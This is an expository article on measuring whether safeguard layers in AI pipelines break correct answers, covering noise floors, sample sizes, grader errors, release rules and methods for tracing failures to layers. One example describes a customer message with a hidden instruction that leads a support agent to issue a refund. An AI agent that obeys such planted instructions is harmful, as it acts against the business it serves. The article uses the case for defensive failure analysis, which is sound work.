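A model's answer to the same prompt can change even when developers change nothing. This can happen even at a temperature of zero, a common setting that in theory removes the randomness from the model's word choices, so that it always gives the same answer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. That order can depend on which other users' requests are in the same batch. A tiny difference in the result can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

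In an example from Rane, a system answered a school mathematics problem correctly in each of three runs, giving 26. Rane then turned on a time-saving feature that shouldn't affect the output. The new answer matched the old one for the first 46% of its text, then contained one extra word and ended with 13.

The noise floor is the share of results that change between two runs of the same unchanged system. Rane measured it for a small model, Qwen3 4B, by sending the same requests in a different order:

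| Test | Questions | Results that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 1.3% to 1.6% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 5.9% to 6.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1,140 | 0.3% to 0.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.4% to 1.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 257 | 0.8% to 1.4% |

The floor is highest for MATH500 because its long solutions give a single changed word more chances to alter the result.

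Rane then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines whose arithmetic for one request doesn't depend on the others in its batch. The model ran about 4% slower, but every answer was now identical, word for word, so the noise floor was zero. Storing intermediate results at lower precision still changed 3.9% of the graded results, and Rane could now attribute all of those changes to the lower precision.

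Developers who rent a model from another company usually can't choose its kernels. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) asked 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, the same 294 questions twice, with the same settings. Of the 4,116 results, 221 (5.4%) changed between runs (115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right). If Lee had added a safeguard with no effect before the second run, anyone simply counting new failures would have attributed 115 to it. McNemar's statistic for these counts is 0.4, so the test would correctly have found no sign of a net change, but it couldn't have shown that the individual failures were due to chance.

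Results also vary for agents, which take many steps to complete a task. In the 60,000 agent runs reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation in scores and sometimes increased it. Ordinary software has a milder form of this randomness. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects come from "flaky" tests, which pass or fail at random.

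Noise could account for some or all of the 20 breaks in the medicines example. If 1.6% of results change by chance, about 16 of 1,000 answers would change, and roughly 8 of those changes would be breaks. At 6%, chance would produce about 30 breaks, more than the 20 observed.

That calculation applies when the generator writes new answers for each half of the comparison. Developers can avoid this source of noise by saving the generator's answers and running the layer on the saved copies. Each of the 20 breaks is then a right answer that the layer itself made wrong. If the layer is a model, it may still break a different set of answers if it is run again.

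The noise floor is also hard to measure precisely. Rane ran the unchanged system three times, and pairs of runs differed on 25 to 62 questions. When Rane estimated the floor from only the pair that differed least, an automatic release check rejected the third run, even though the system hadn't changed. Rane therefore recommends at least three runs, some with the requests in a different order. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) similarly warns that a small pilot can show that noise exists but can't measure it well.

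### Using repeated runs to confirm a break

After a paired comparison produces a list of possible new failures, developers can run each of those inputs several more times with and without the safeguard. They should ignore the original results, because they chose these inputs because they failed with the safeguard, and some will have failed by chance.

Suppose the layer has no effect on an input that the system answers correctly half the time. The chance that three new runs without the layer are all correct and three with it are all wrong is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The chance is even lower for inputs that the system answers correctly more or less often. Among 20 possible breaks, fewer than one on average would show this pattern by chance. With five runs each way, the chance falls to 1 in 1,024.

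Partial breaks are harder to confirm. If the layer lowers an input's success rate from 90% to 60%, developers would need about 25 runs with the layer and 25 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That many runs might be reasonable for a question about a lethal dose, but not for every item in a large test.

Repeated runs can help show whether a safeguard broke a particular answer, but they can't replace a larger set of inputs for estimating how often it breaks answers. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran models five times on each of a set of coding problems. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, all five times on about 80% of the problems, so running those problems again would have added little. For the typical model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error on its score by only about 14%.

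### How many items a rare break requires

A test can miss a rare break simply because it contains too few right answers. If a layer breaks a share *b* of right answers, the chance that none of *n* right answers breaks is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one break, *n* has to be about 3/*b*:

| Break rate | Right answers needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
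| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Even if a developer tests 300 right answers and the safeguard breaks none of them, the developer can conclude only that it probably breaks fewer than 1% of right answers.

Random variation between runs makes rare failures harder to detect. Suppose a safeguard breaks 0.1% of correct answers, and another 1% fail by chance on any given run. A test of 3,000 correct answers would show about 33 failures, only 3 of them caused by the safeguard. Developers would have to rerun all 33 to find those 3.

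They also need large tests to detect a small net decline. The power formula that Kübler and colleagues give implies that, for an 80% chance of detecting a decline at the usual 5% threshold:

*items needed ≈ 6.2 × share of results that change / (fall in accuracy)²*

To detect a one-percentage-point fall in accuracy, developers need about 1,200 test items if 2% of results change between the two versions, and about 6,200 if 10% do. Reducing random changes in results therefore lets them test far fewer items.

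Kübler and colleagues suggest another way to reduce testing, which is to drop items whose results are unlikely to change. They cut one large test by almost half and kept most of the items whose results did change. This makes sense for compressed models, where the answers at risk are mostly those the model was already unsure of. It would be risky for a new filter, which can cause failures on questions the model had always answered correctly. Fable 5's filters blocked the question "What is protein?", which developers might well have dropped as too easy.

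### Keeping the layer out of the measurement

Developers sometimes measure a system's errors with the same verifier that filters its output, because that verifier is already running. This measurement leaves out any errors the verifier misses. In the medicines example, the checker accepts 760 right answers and 80 wrong ones when used as a gate. If it gives the same verdicts when it grades those answers, it will report no errors, although 9.5% of the answers are wrong.

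*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* describes a real example, an experiment on school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The researchers retrained the cascade's cheap model on the corrections that replaced its rejected answers. The verifier's estimate of the error rate among delivered answers stayed near 3% in every round of training, but the actual rate, measured against the correct answers, ranged from 14% to 32%. Without retraining, the actual rate was about 13%, so retraining was making the product worse, and the developers' usual measurements would not have revealed it. The experiment used a single training run, so the exact path of the error rate could differ in another, but the gap between the estimated and actual rates is much too large to be explained by that variation.

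This mistake can make a revision layer's new failures look like fixes. In the medicines example, the layer flagged 40 right answers and made 20 of them wrong. If the layer's own checker did the grading, those 20 would count as wrong before revision, and as right afterwards if the checker accepted the rewritten versions.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* recommends regularly checking a small sample of outputs against independently established answers. The sample should be random so that it includes errors the verifier misses. These audits are more useful for measuring errors than for reducing them. In a simulation where 40% of items were audited and the results were used for retraining, the final error rate fell only from 25% to 22%, because the verifier could already judge most of the audited items.

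### Errors made by the grader

A separate grader can also make mistakes. Many tests use a small program, called an answer extractor, to find the final answer in a model's text. For example, if a new safeguard adds a warning after the answer, the extractor may pick up the wrong words and record a new failure even though the answer is still correct.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examines eight cybersecurity tests for errors of this kind. Changing the extractor moved scores by a median of 1.3 points, but it moved one score by 79.7 points. Another test cut off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers and produced a line break before giving any answer, so the test recorded blanks. Fixing this and the related settings raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

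Berriche and colleagues isolated the extractor's effect by regrading saved outputs with a different extractor. The text is the same, so any change in the score comes from the grading. They also ran an automated checker on 998 questions where most models disagreed with the answer key, and it found the key wrong on 238. Polat and colleagues' band-gap comparison likewise marked correct values as errors.

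If the grader is also a model, it adds to the noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that even at a temperature of zero, GPT-4o-mini reversed 2.8% of its verdicts on repeated trials and GPT-4.1-mini reversed 7.9%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the rate ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A grader that reverses 5% of its verdicts would change about 50 of 1,000 grades even if a layer left every answer untouched. Developers can prevent much of this by grading each distinct text only once, so that an answer the layer returns unchanged keeps its grade.

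### Test suites of past failures and successes

Software developers guard against regressions with a set of tests that they rerun after every change. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes such a set for an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. It combines the platform's core tasks with failures that developers have seen before, such as an answer that mixed old and current procedures. The developers rerun the tests whenever they change the model, the prompts, the document ranking method, or much of the document collection. When testers find a new way to make the assistant misbehave, they add a permanent test for it.

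The test suite needs many questions that the system answers correctly without the safeguard, because a new failure can only appear where the answer was previously right. For a filter, these should include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, since harmful requests alone can't reveal false alarms.

Developers can also fit a system to its tests without improving it elsewhere. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends hiding some test cases from the people who write the prompts. If someone inspects a hidden case to debug a change, that case moves to the ordinary suite and a new hidden case replaces it. The method also counts unnecessary refusals and unnecessary handovers to a person as failures, so a system can't pass by sending every difficult case to human reviewers.

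To deal with noise, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* has the system attempt each case several times and counts the case as passed only if every attempt succeeds. In its example, all safety cases and at least 95% of quality cases must pass. Repeating each case this way catches failures that a single run would often miss, but it also penalizes ordinary variation. A case that succeeds 98% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding five times in a row. With 100 such cases, about 10 would fail each time an unchanged system was tested. Developers therefore need to know how the old version scores under the same rule.

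### Release rules that count breaks

A release rule determines whether a new version may replace the old one. Zhang's rule in *AgentDevel* treats a change from pass to fail as more serious than a missed improvement. It also considers whether the fixes match the problem the change was meant to solve. The rule rejected a version with 42 fixes and 28 breaks. The match was 41% for that version and at least 74% for the accepted ones. A change that fixes many unrelated cases may have side effects, or the fixes may be noise.

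Zhang also ran the development process without the rule, on a set of tasks that involve using websites:

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Final test score | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| Cases fixed | 214 | 230 |
| Cases broken | 18 | 95 |
| Share of cases broken | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Releases that broke too many cases | 0 | 4 |

Without the rule, the final score was 0.8 points higher, but the process broke more than five times as many cases along the way. A team that judged versions by the score alone would have preferred the process without the rule. For users who rely on a task that already works, the higher score probably doesn't make up for the added failures.

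The rule has no fixed threshold, so each team must decide how many breaks to accept. It also compares only one run of each version, which makes small counts hard to interpret. Zhang's process rejected one version that broke 15 cases and fixed 9. If breaks and fixes were equally likely, at least 15 of the 24 changes would be breaks about 15% of the time. The process also rejected a version with 3 breaks and 2 fixes, which is no evidence of harm. A team loses only some progress by rejecting a harmless version, so this caution may be reasonable, but rerunning the broken cases would show which rejections were justified.

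The rule also does not protect cases outside the development set. Zhang keeps a separate test set for a single final measurement, so a release can break cases in that set without the rule detecting it.

### Testing groups of similar inputs

Single results are noisy and averages hide too much, so Muse and colleagues test groups of 5 to 19 similar inputs. Their program forms the groups from logs of how the system worked on each bug, such as which files it opened and when it ran tests. It puts bugs together if the system handled them similarly and fixed either nearly all or nearly none of them.

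Results for individual groups showed regressions that several large overall improvements had hidden. After one change to the instructions, the share of bugs fixed rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of 60 groups got worse. After an upgrade from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the share rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, and 7 of 52 groups got worse.

Some of these regressions are probably noise. Muse and colleagues count a group as worse if even one more bug in it goes unfixed. Many groups contain only bugs that the old version fixed, so they can't improve, and a single unlucky result counts them as worse. A stricter definition, or a few repeated runs, would give a better estimate of how many groups actually declined.

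The method can also save testing time. It uses one to four bugs from each group to predict which groups have got worse, so developers can examine those first. Its rankings beat a random order by 8% to 49% on a measure of how early the affected groups appear. But it needs detailed logs, and the researchers have tried it only on software bugs. The groups also contain only inputs already in the test suite.

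### Audits of real traffic

No test suite contains every kind of request users will send. Someone may write in an unexpected language, paste in a damaged file or ask about a drug that came out last week. A safeguard layer can break the answers to such requests for months while every test passes.

Developers can find some of these failures by having auditors check samples of both accepted and flagged outputs, since the two contain different errors. In the medicines example, auditors who looked only at the 160 flagged answers would find the 20 new failures and the 60 failed repairs, but none of the 80 wrong answers that the layer accepted. Auditors who looked only at a sample of accepted answers would find some of those 80 but none of the new failures. A layer that adds documents to the prompt before the generator writes can change any answer, so new failures can appear in both samples.

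Auditors also need the saved answers from before the layer acted, to tell new failures from persistent ones. Zhou suggests shadow deployment, in which a system runs alongside the existing process and developers record its outputs without acting on them. Running a single layer this way lets auditors compare outputs with and without the layer on the same real requests, including ones nobody thought to test. For a gate or a revision layer, reviewers looking for new failures need to read only the outputs the layer blocked or changed.

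*Agentic Behavior Engineering* proposes that a system compare every real request with the situations in its test suite and group the requests that resemble none of them. Experts examine the larger groups and write new tests for them. The method is designed to catch fluent answers to questions outside the system's intended scope, which would trigger no error message. An isolated odd request may never become part of a group large enough for experts to examine.

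All of these methods can miss the rarest breaks. If a layer breaks one answer in a million and developers run it in shadow on 10,000 requests a day for a month, they have about a one in four chance of recording at least one case.

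## How a new failure is traced to a layer

Repeated runs can confirm that a pipeline breaks an answer, but developers still have to find the layer responsible. This can take weeks when several things change at once. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. It eventually traced the problems to three changes: a new default for how much the model reasons, a caching bug, and an instruction to write less.

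Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The instruction to write less, in use for four days in April, hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes," so a test of that instruction alone might not have revealed the harm. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality, and that its staff were using different builds from the public.

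### Where an error appears and what caused it

Suppose a model correctly gives a dose of 500 mg. A checking layer wrongly flags the answer, a rewriting layer changes the dose to 50 mg, and a gate that looks only for overdoses accepts it. The error first appears in the rewriting layer's output. The gate could have stopped it by also looking for underdoses. Removing the checking layer would have prevented the error, because the rewriting layer acts only on flagged answers. Removing the rewriting layer would have prevented it too, but removing the gate would have made no difference.

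The step that does the damage can come after the mistake. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a customer message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The support agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. A safeguard that blocks the refund call would prevent the loss, but the agent made its mistake one step earlier, when it decided to refund the order.

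### What the logs must hold

To separate these possibilities, developers need more than the final answer:

| What to record | What it helps developers do |
|---|---|
| The text each layer receives and returns, including retrieved passages and tool results | Find where the answer first became wrong |
| Each layer's verdict, score and threshold, and which layers ran | Tell a missed error from a failed repair |
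| Versions of the models, prompts, rules and document collection | Rebuild the pipeline as it was |
| Settings, random seeds, timeouts and failed calls | Tell a layer's fault from chance or an outage |

A record of a run can look complete but lack what is needed to replay the run faithfully. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states from the middle of runs in a test environment where tools fail at random. They then restored each state and continued the run with a fixed program in place of a model. The restored run differed from the original for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

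The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because five copies of the same state always agreed, and neither would comparing final grades, which never changed. Developers should therefore replay an unedited run and compare it with the original step by step before they trust an edited replay.

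### Removing layers and testing combinations

The most direct test is to remove one layer and run the same inputs again in a paired comparison. For example, a pipeline has two layers, A and then B, and developers test every combination on 1,000 inputs:

| Layers | Errors |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| A only | 160 |
| B only | 170 |
| A, then B | 165 |

Used alone, safeguard A removes 40 errors and safeguard B removes 30. But when developers add B after A, errors rise from 160 to 165, so B causes more errors than it removes in the deployed pipeline.

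This can happen even if B behaves the same way each time. Suppose B always breaks 10 right answers. Used alone, it also fixes 40 wrong ones, for a net gain of 30. If A has already fixed most of those 40, there may be only 5 left for B to fix, for a net loss of 5.

Removing one layer at a time from the full pipeline would reveal the harm from B, since errors fall by 5 without it. But it would also make A look nearly useless, because errors rise by only 5 without A. These two effects sum to zero, although the layers together remove 35 errors. Testing each layer alone overstates their combined benefit, because the separate reductions total 70. Developers need results with neither layer, with each layer alone, and with both to see that the layers mostly fix the same errors.

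The same four runs can explain an individual new failure. If an answer is right with no layers and wrong with both, there are four possibilities:

| With A only | With B only | Explanation | Effect of removing one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | A breaks the answer | Only removing A helps |
| Right | Wrong | B breaks the answer | Only removing B helps |
| Right | Right | The layers break it together | Removing either helps |
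| Wrong | Wrong | Each layer is enough to break it | Removing just one doesn't help |

In the last case, one-at-a-time removal would wrongly clear both layers.

Each added layer doubles the number of possible layer combinations, so five layers have 32 and ten have 1,024. Instead of testing all 1,024, developers could test the full pipeline and every version with one or two layers missing, which takes 56 versions. That would miss any failure that disappears only when they remove three or more layers.

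### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Developers may want a single number for each layer, for example to decide which ones justify their cost. One way to get it is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a total among the players in a game. A layer's Shapley value is the average change it makes over every order in which developers could add the layers. With two layers there are only two orders:

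| Order of adding | Errors removed by A | Errors removed by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 40 | −5 |
| B first | 5 | 30 |
| Average | 22.5 | 12.5 |

The values add up to 35, the total number of errors removed, so no removed error is counted twice or left out. But B's credit is positive, at 12.5, even though B adds 5 errors in the deployed order, because the average includes the 30 errors B would remove if A were absent. A team that kept every layer with positive credit would keep B and have 165 errors instead of 160. To decide whether to keep a layer, developers should check how the error count changes when they remove it from the deployed pipeline.

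In this calculation, "order" means the order in which layers are added to the comparison. The complete pipeline runs A before B in both rows. Running B before A might produce a different number of errors, and developers would have to test that separately.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

Combination tests compare whole pipelines. To explain a single bad run, developers can go back to one step, change it and let the run continue. Shah's software, released in June 2026, does this for agents. It can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit what the model has seen or switch to another model. Its basic operation, resampling, has the model choose again at the same step with nothing else changed.

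To resample a step, the software keeps all earlier actions unchanged, has the model generate that step again, and lets the run finish. Because the model's output may differ each time, the software repeats this many times and calculates the share of runs that end badly. It then compares that share with the original outcome and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome, because the size of the change alone doesn't identify the cause. If the support agent would decide to issue the refund in 40% of new attempts, resampling either the decision or the earlier order lookup leads to a refund about 40% of the time, because the model makes the decision again in both cases. Resampling the refund call changes almost nothing, since the agent has already decided, so the decision is the step to choose.

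Shah tested the method on small synthetic processes with known causes. In one with three steps, the method correctly identified the middle step as decisive. In another, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. Resampling one step at a time gave those two steps too much combined credit. Shapley values gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and gave about zero to a third, irrelevant step. The total was 0.909, compared with a theoretical value of 0.91.

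These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are simple and known. Shah gives no accuracy figure for real failures, and the demonstrations use simulated tools. Replaying a run with real tools could issue a second refund. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah proposes measuring how often replayed actions match the originals but publishes no match rate.

Developers can test whether a rewriting layer caused a failure by replacing its output with the text it received and rerunning everything after it, which in effect removes the layer from that run. This takes less computation than rerunning the whole pipeline, and it avoids new random variation in the generator's answer.

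### Patterns across many runs

Some methods look for the layers that go wrong most often when the system fails. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) does this for systems made of several neural networks. It runs the system on an image and on an altered version, such as the same scene in fog, and tests whether each module's output stays consistent. An object detector, for example, shouldn't detect new objects just because of the fog. This comparison doesn't require correct answers for the intermediate steps, which developers rarely have.

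SETA counts a run as a failure if any module is inconsistent. A module's failure contribution is the share of failed runs in which its own output was inconsistent, and its weight is:

*weight = module's failure contribution / sum of all modules' failure contributions*

Suppose a retrieval layer is inconsistent in 80 of 100 failed runs, and the generator, which relies on its passages, is inconsistent in all 100. If each layer is weighted by its share of the 180 inconsistencies, retrieval gets 44% of the blame and the generator gets 56%, even if better retrieval would have prevented 80 of the failures.

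Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on a rail-inspection system in which a detector passes signs and signals to other networks that classify them. The detector had the highest score for every kind of image change they list, so it is a sensible place to start looking. They acknowledge that the scores are correlational, and the scores are less useful as exact shares of blame. The scores for brightness changes add up to 1.05, although the formula requires a total of 1.

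### Separating decisions from infrastructure faults

Each of these methods can trace a failure only to the causes it tests. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) gives an example where the real cause could be missed. An agent waits for confirmation of a payment, never receives it and closes the order. The payment went through, but the confirmation was lost. A method that can change only the agent's actions will wrongly attribute the failure to one of those actions.

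Sharma's simulation can also restore lost or delayed messages, so it can divide any loss into three parts:

- The infrastructure effect is the actual loss minus the loss with all messages repaired.
- The decision effect is the loss with all messages repaired minus what the best available agent would have lost under the same conditions.
- The remainder is what even that agent would have lost.

The parts always add up to the actual loss, but the first two can be negative. One agent, which shipped goods at the first sign of payment, did slightly better with the faults than without them, because a lost message sometimes kept it from shipping too early.

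Sharma then planted known faults in 365 simulated orders and measured how often each method found the true cause:

| Method | One fault | Two faults, both needed | Two faults, either enough | Replays per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the agent's actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70.5 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
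| Shapley values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

The first method has zeros because its design gives it no way to identify a message. In the third row, searching for the smallest sufficient set of repairs was as accurate as Shapley values but needed less than 1% of the replays. Developers could search layers in the same way, first removing each one alone and then removing pairs.

The simulated agents follow fixed rules, so every replay gives an exact answer. With a language model, each replay would need several runs, and the results would be less certain. When Sharma did not plant the faults, cases that no single repair helped were also uncommon, at 5.6% of the orders with an infrastructure loss. In an output pipeline, a database timeout that leaves the retrieval layer with no passages might be the equivalent of a lost message. Unless developers log the timeout and can replay the run without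 it, they may spend time improving a search method that works.

### Models that read the logs

Replays take a lot of compute, so many researchers instead have a model read the log of a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. The usual test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. Human experts marked the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

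In one run, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooks *Demon Slayer* in that table at step 16, and the answer at step 19 gives five films instead of six. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that correctly identified step 16 as the decisive error by tracing how each step used information from earlier ones.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its method, CHIEF, divides the log into subtasks, has a model write a standard of success for each, and works backward from the failure. It then sets aside errors that came from an earlier step or that the agents later corrected. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead filters the log first. Its program, DuoTrace, learns what successful runs look like and keeps only the most unusual fifth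 of the steps, along with the steps directly connected to them.

The table shows how often each method identified the exact step. The 58 hand-built cases have longer logs than the 126 generated by an algorithm.

| Method | All cases | Hand-built | Algorithm-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, simple prompt | 16.3% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, simple prompt | 32.6% | 19.0% | 38.9% |
| FAMAS, which compares repeated replays | 29.3% | 41.4% | 23.8% |
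| CHIEF | 44.8% | 29.3% | 52.0% |
| CORRECT, a log-reading method, with DuoTrace | 50.0% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | Not given | Not given |

Even the best of these methods names the wrong step in almost half the cases. CHIEF's figures also depend on having the task's correct answer, without which its accuracy on the algorithm-generated cases falls to 45.6%. Random guessing gets 19.1% of those cases right, slightly more than GPT-5 with a simple prompt. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules that always name the first, middle or last step.

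Log readers are better at narrowing the search than at finding the exact step. With a simple prompt, GLM-5.2 named the exact step in 17.9% of cases but came within three steps in 68.5%. DeFA with the same model named the right agent in 72.3% of cases, and naming an agent is closer to naming a layer than naming a step is. Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers, because Who&When counts only one step as correct even when two agents share responsibility.

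Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark built by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. DeFA reached 80.3% on a sample of its text cases. But the insertion can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without using the other steps. It found the inserted error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of the runs of another.

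In the first system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on these cases scored nearly 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The accuracy of untrained models fell by at most 9 points.

On another benchmark, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 were equally accurate overall, but GPT-4.1 was right on 54.5% of the natural errors and the classifier on 20.0%. Developers should therefore test a log reader on real failures from their own pipeline whose causes they have confirmed by replay.

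### When to intervene

Developers can trace a new failure from the log alone when it records the change directly. If a gate withheld a correct answer, the logged verdict shows that the gate caused the failure. If a rewriting layer received a correct answer and returned a wrong one, and no later layer altered it, developers can see that the rewriting layer introduced the error. They may still need a replay to find out whether a later gate would have blocked the original answer.

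A layer that acts before the generator leaves no such record. When retrieval adds passages to a prompt, the log contains only the answer written with them, so developers have to remove the passages and run the model again to see what it would write without them. They also need this kind of test when layers may interact, or when they are deciding whether to remove a layer permanently.

Developers need several runs of each version, as they do when confirming a break, because an answer may recover by chance after they remove a layer. For hosted models, which may never reproduce a run exactly, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing repeated runs with and without the change.

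These tests can require many runs. To examine 20 suspected breaks in a five-layer pipeline, with five runs of each version, developers would need 600 runs to test the full pipeline and each single removal. Testing all 32 combinations of layers would take 3,200 runs. If developers can use the logs to narrow the likely cause to two layers, testing the four combinations of those two would take 400 runs, but it would miss a cause in another layer.

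Reading logs also takes computation, but usually less than replaying does. On the longer Who&When cases, CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per failure, while FAMAS used about 432,000. But FAMAS was the most accurate method in the table on those cases, so the extra computation may be worthwhile when a log is long and the failure is serious.

Developers can avoid some of this work by adding layers one at a time. If they turn on a new layer for a random share of requests and change nothing else, any lasting difference between those requests and the rest measures the layer's effect in the live pipeline. According to InfoQ, Anthropic plans to release changes gradually, run broader tests on every change to its system prompts, and track prompt versions more carefully.
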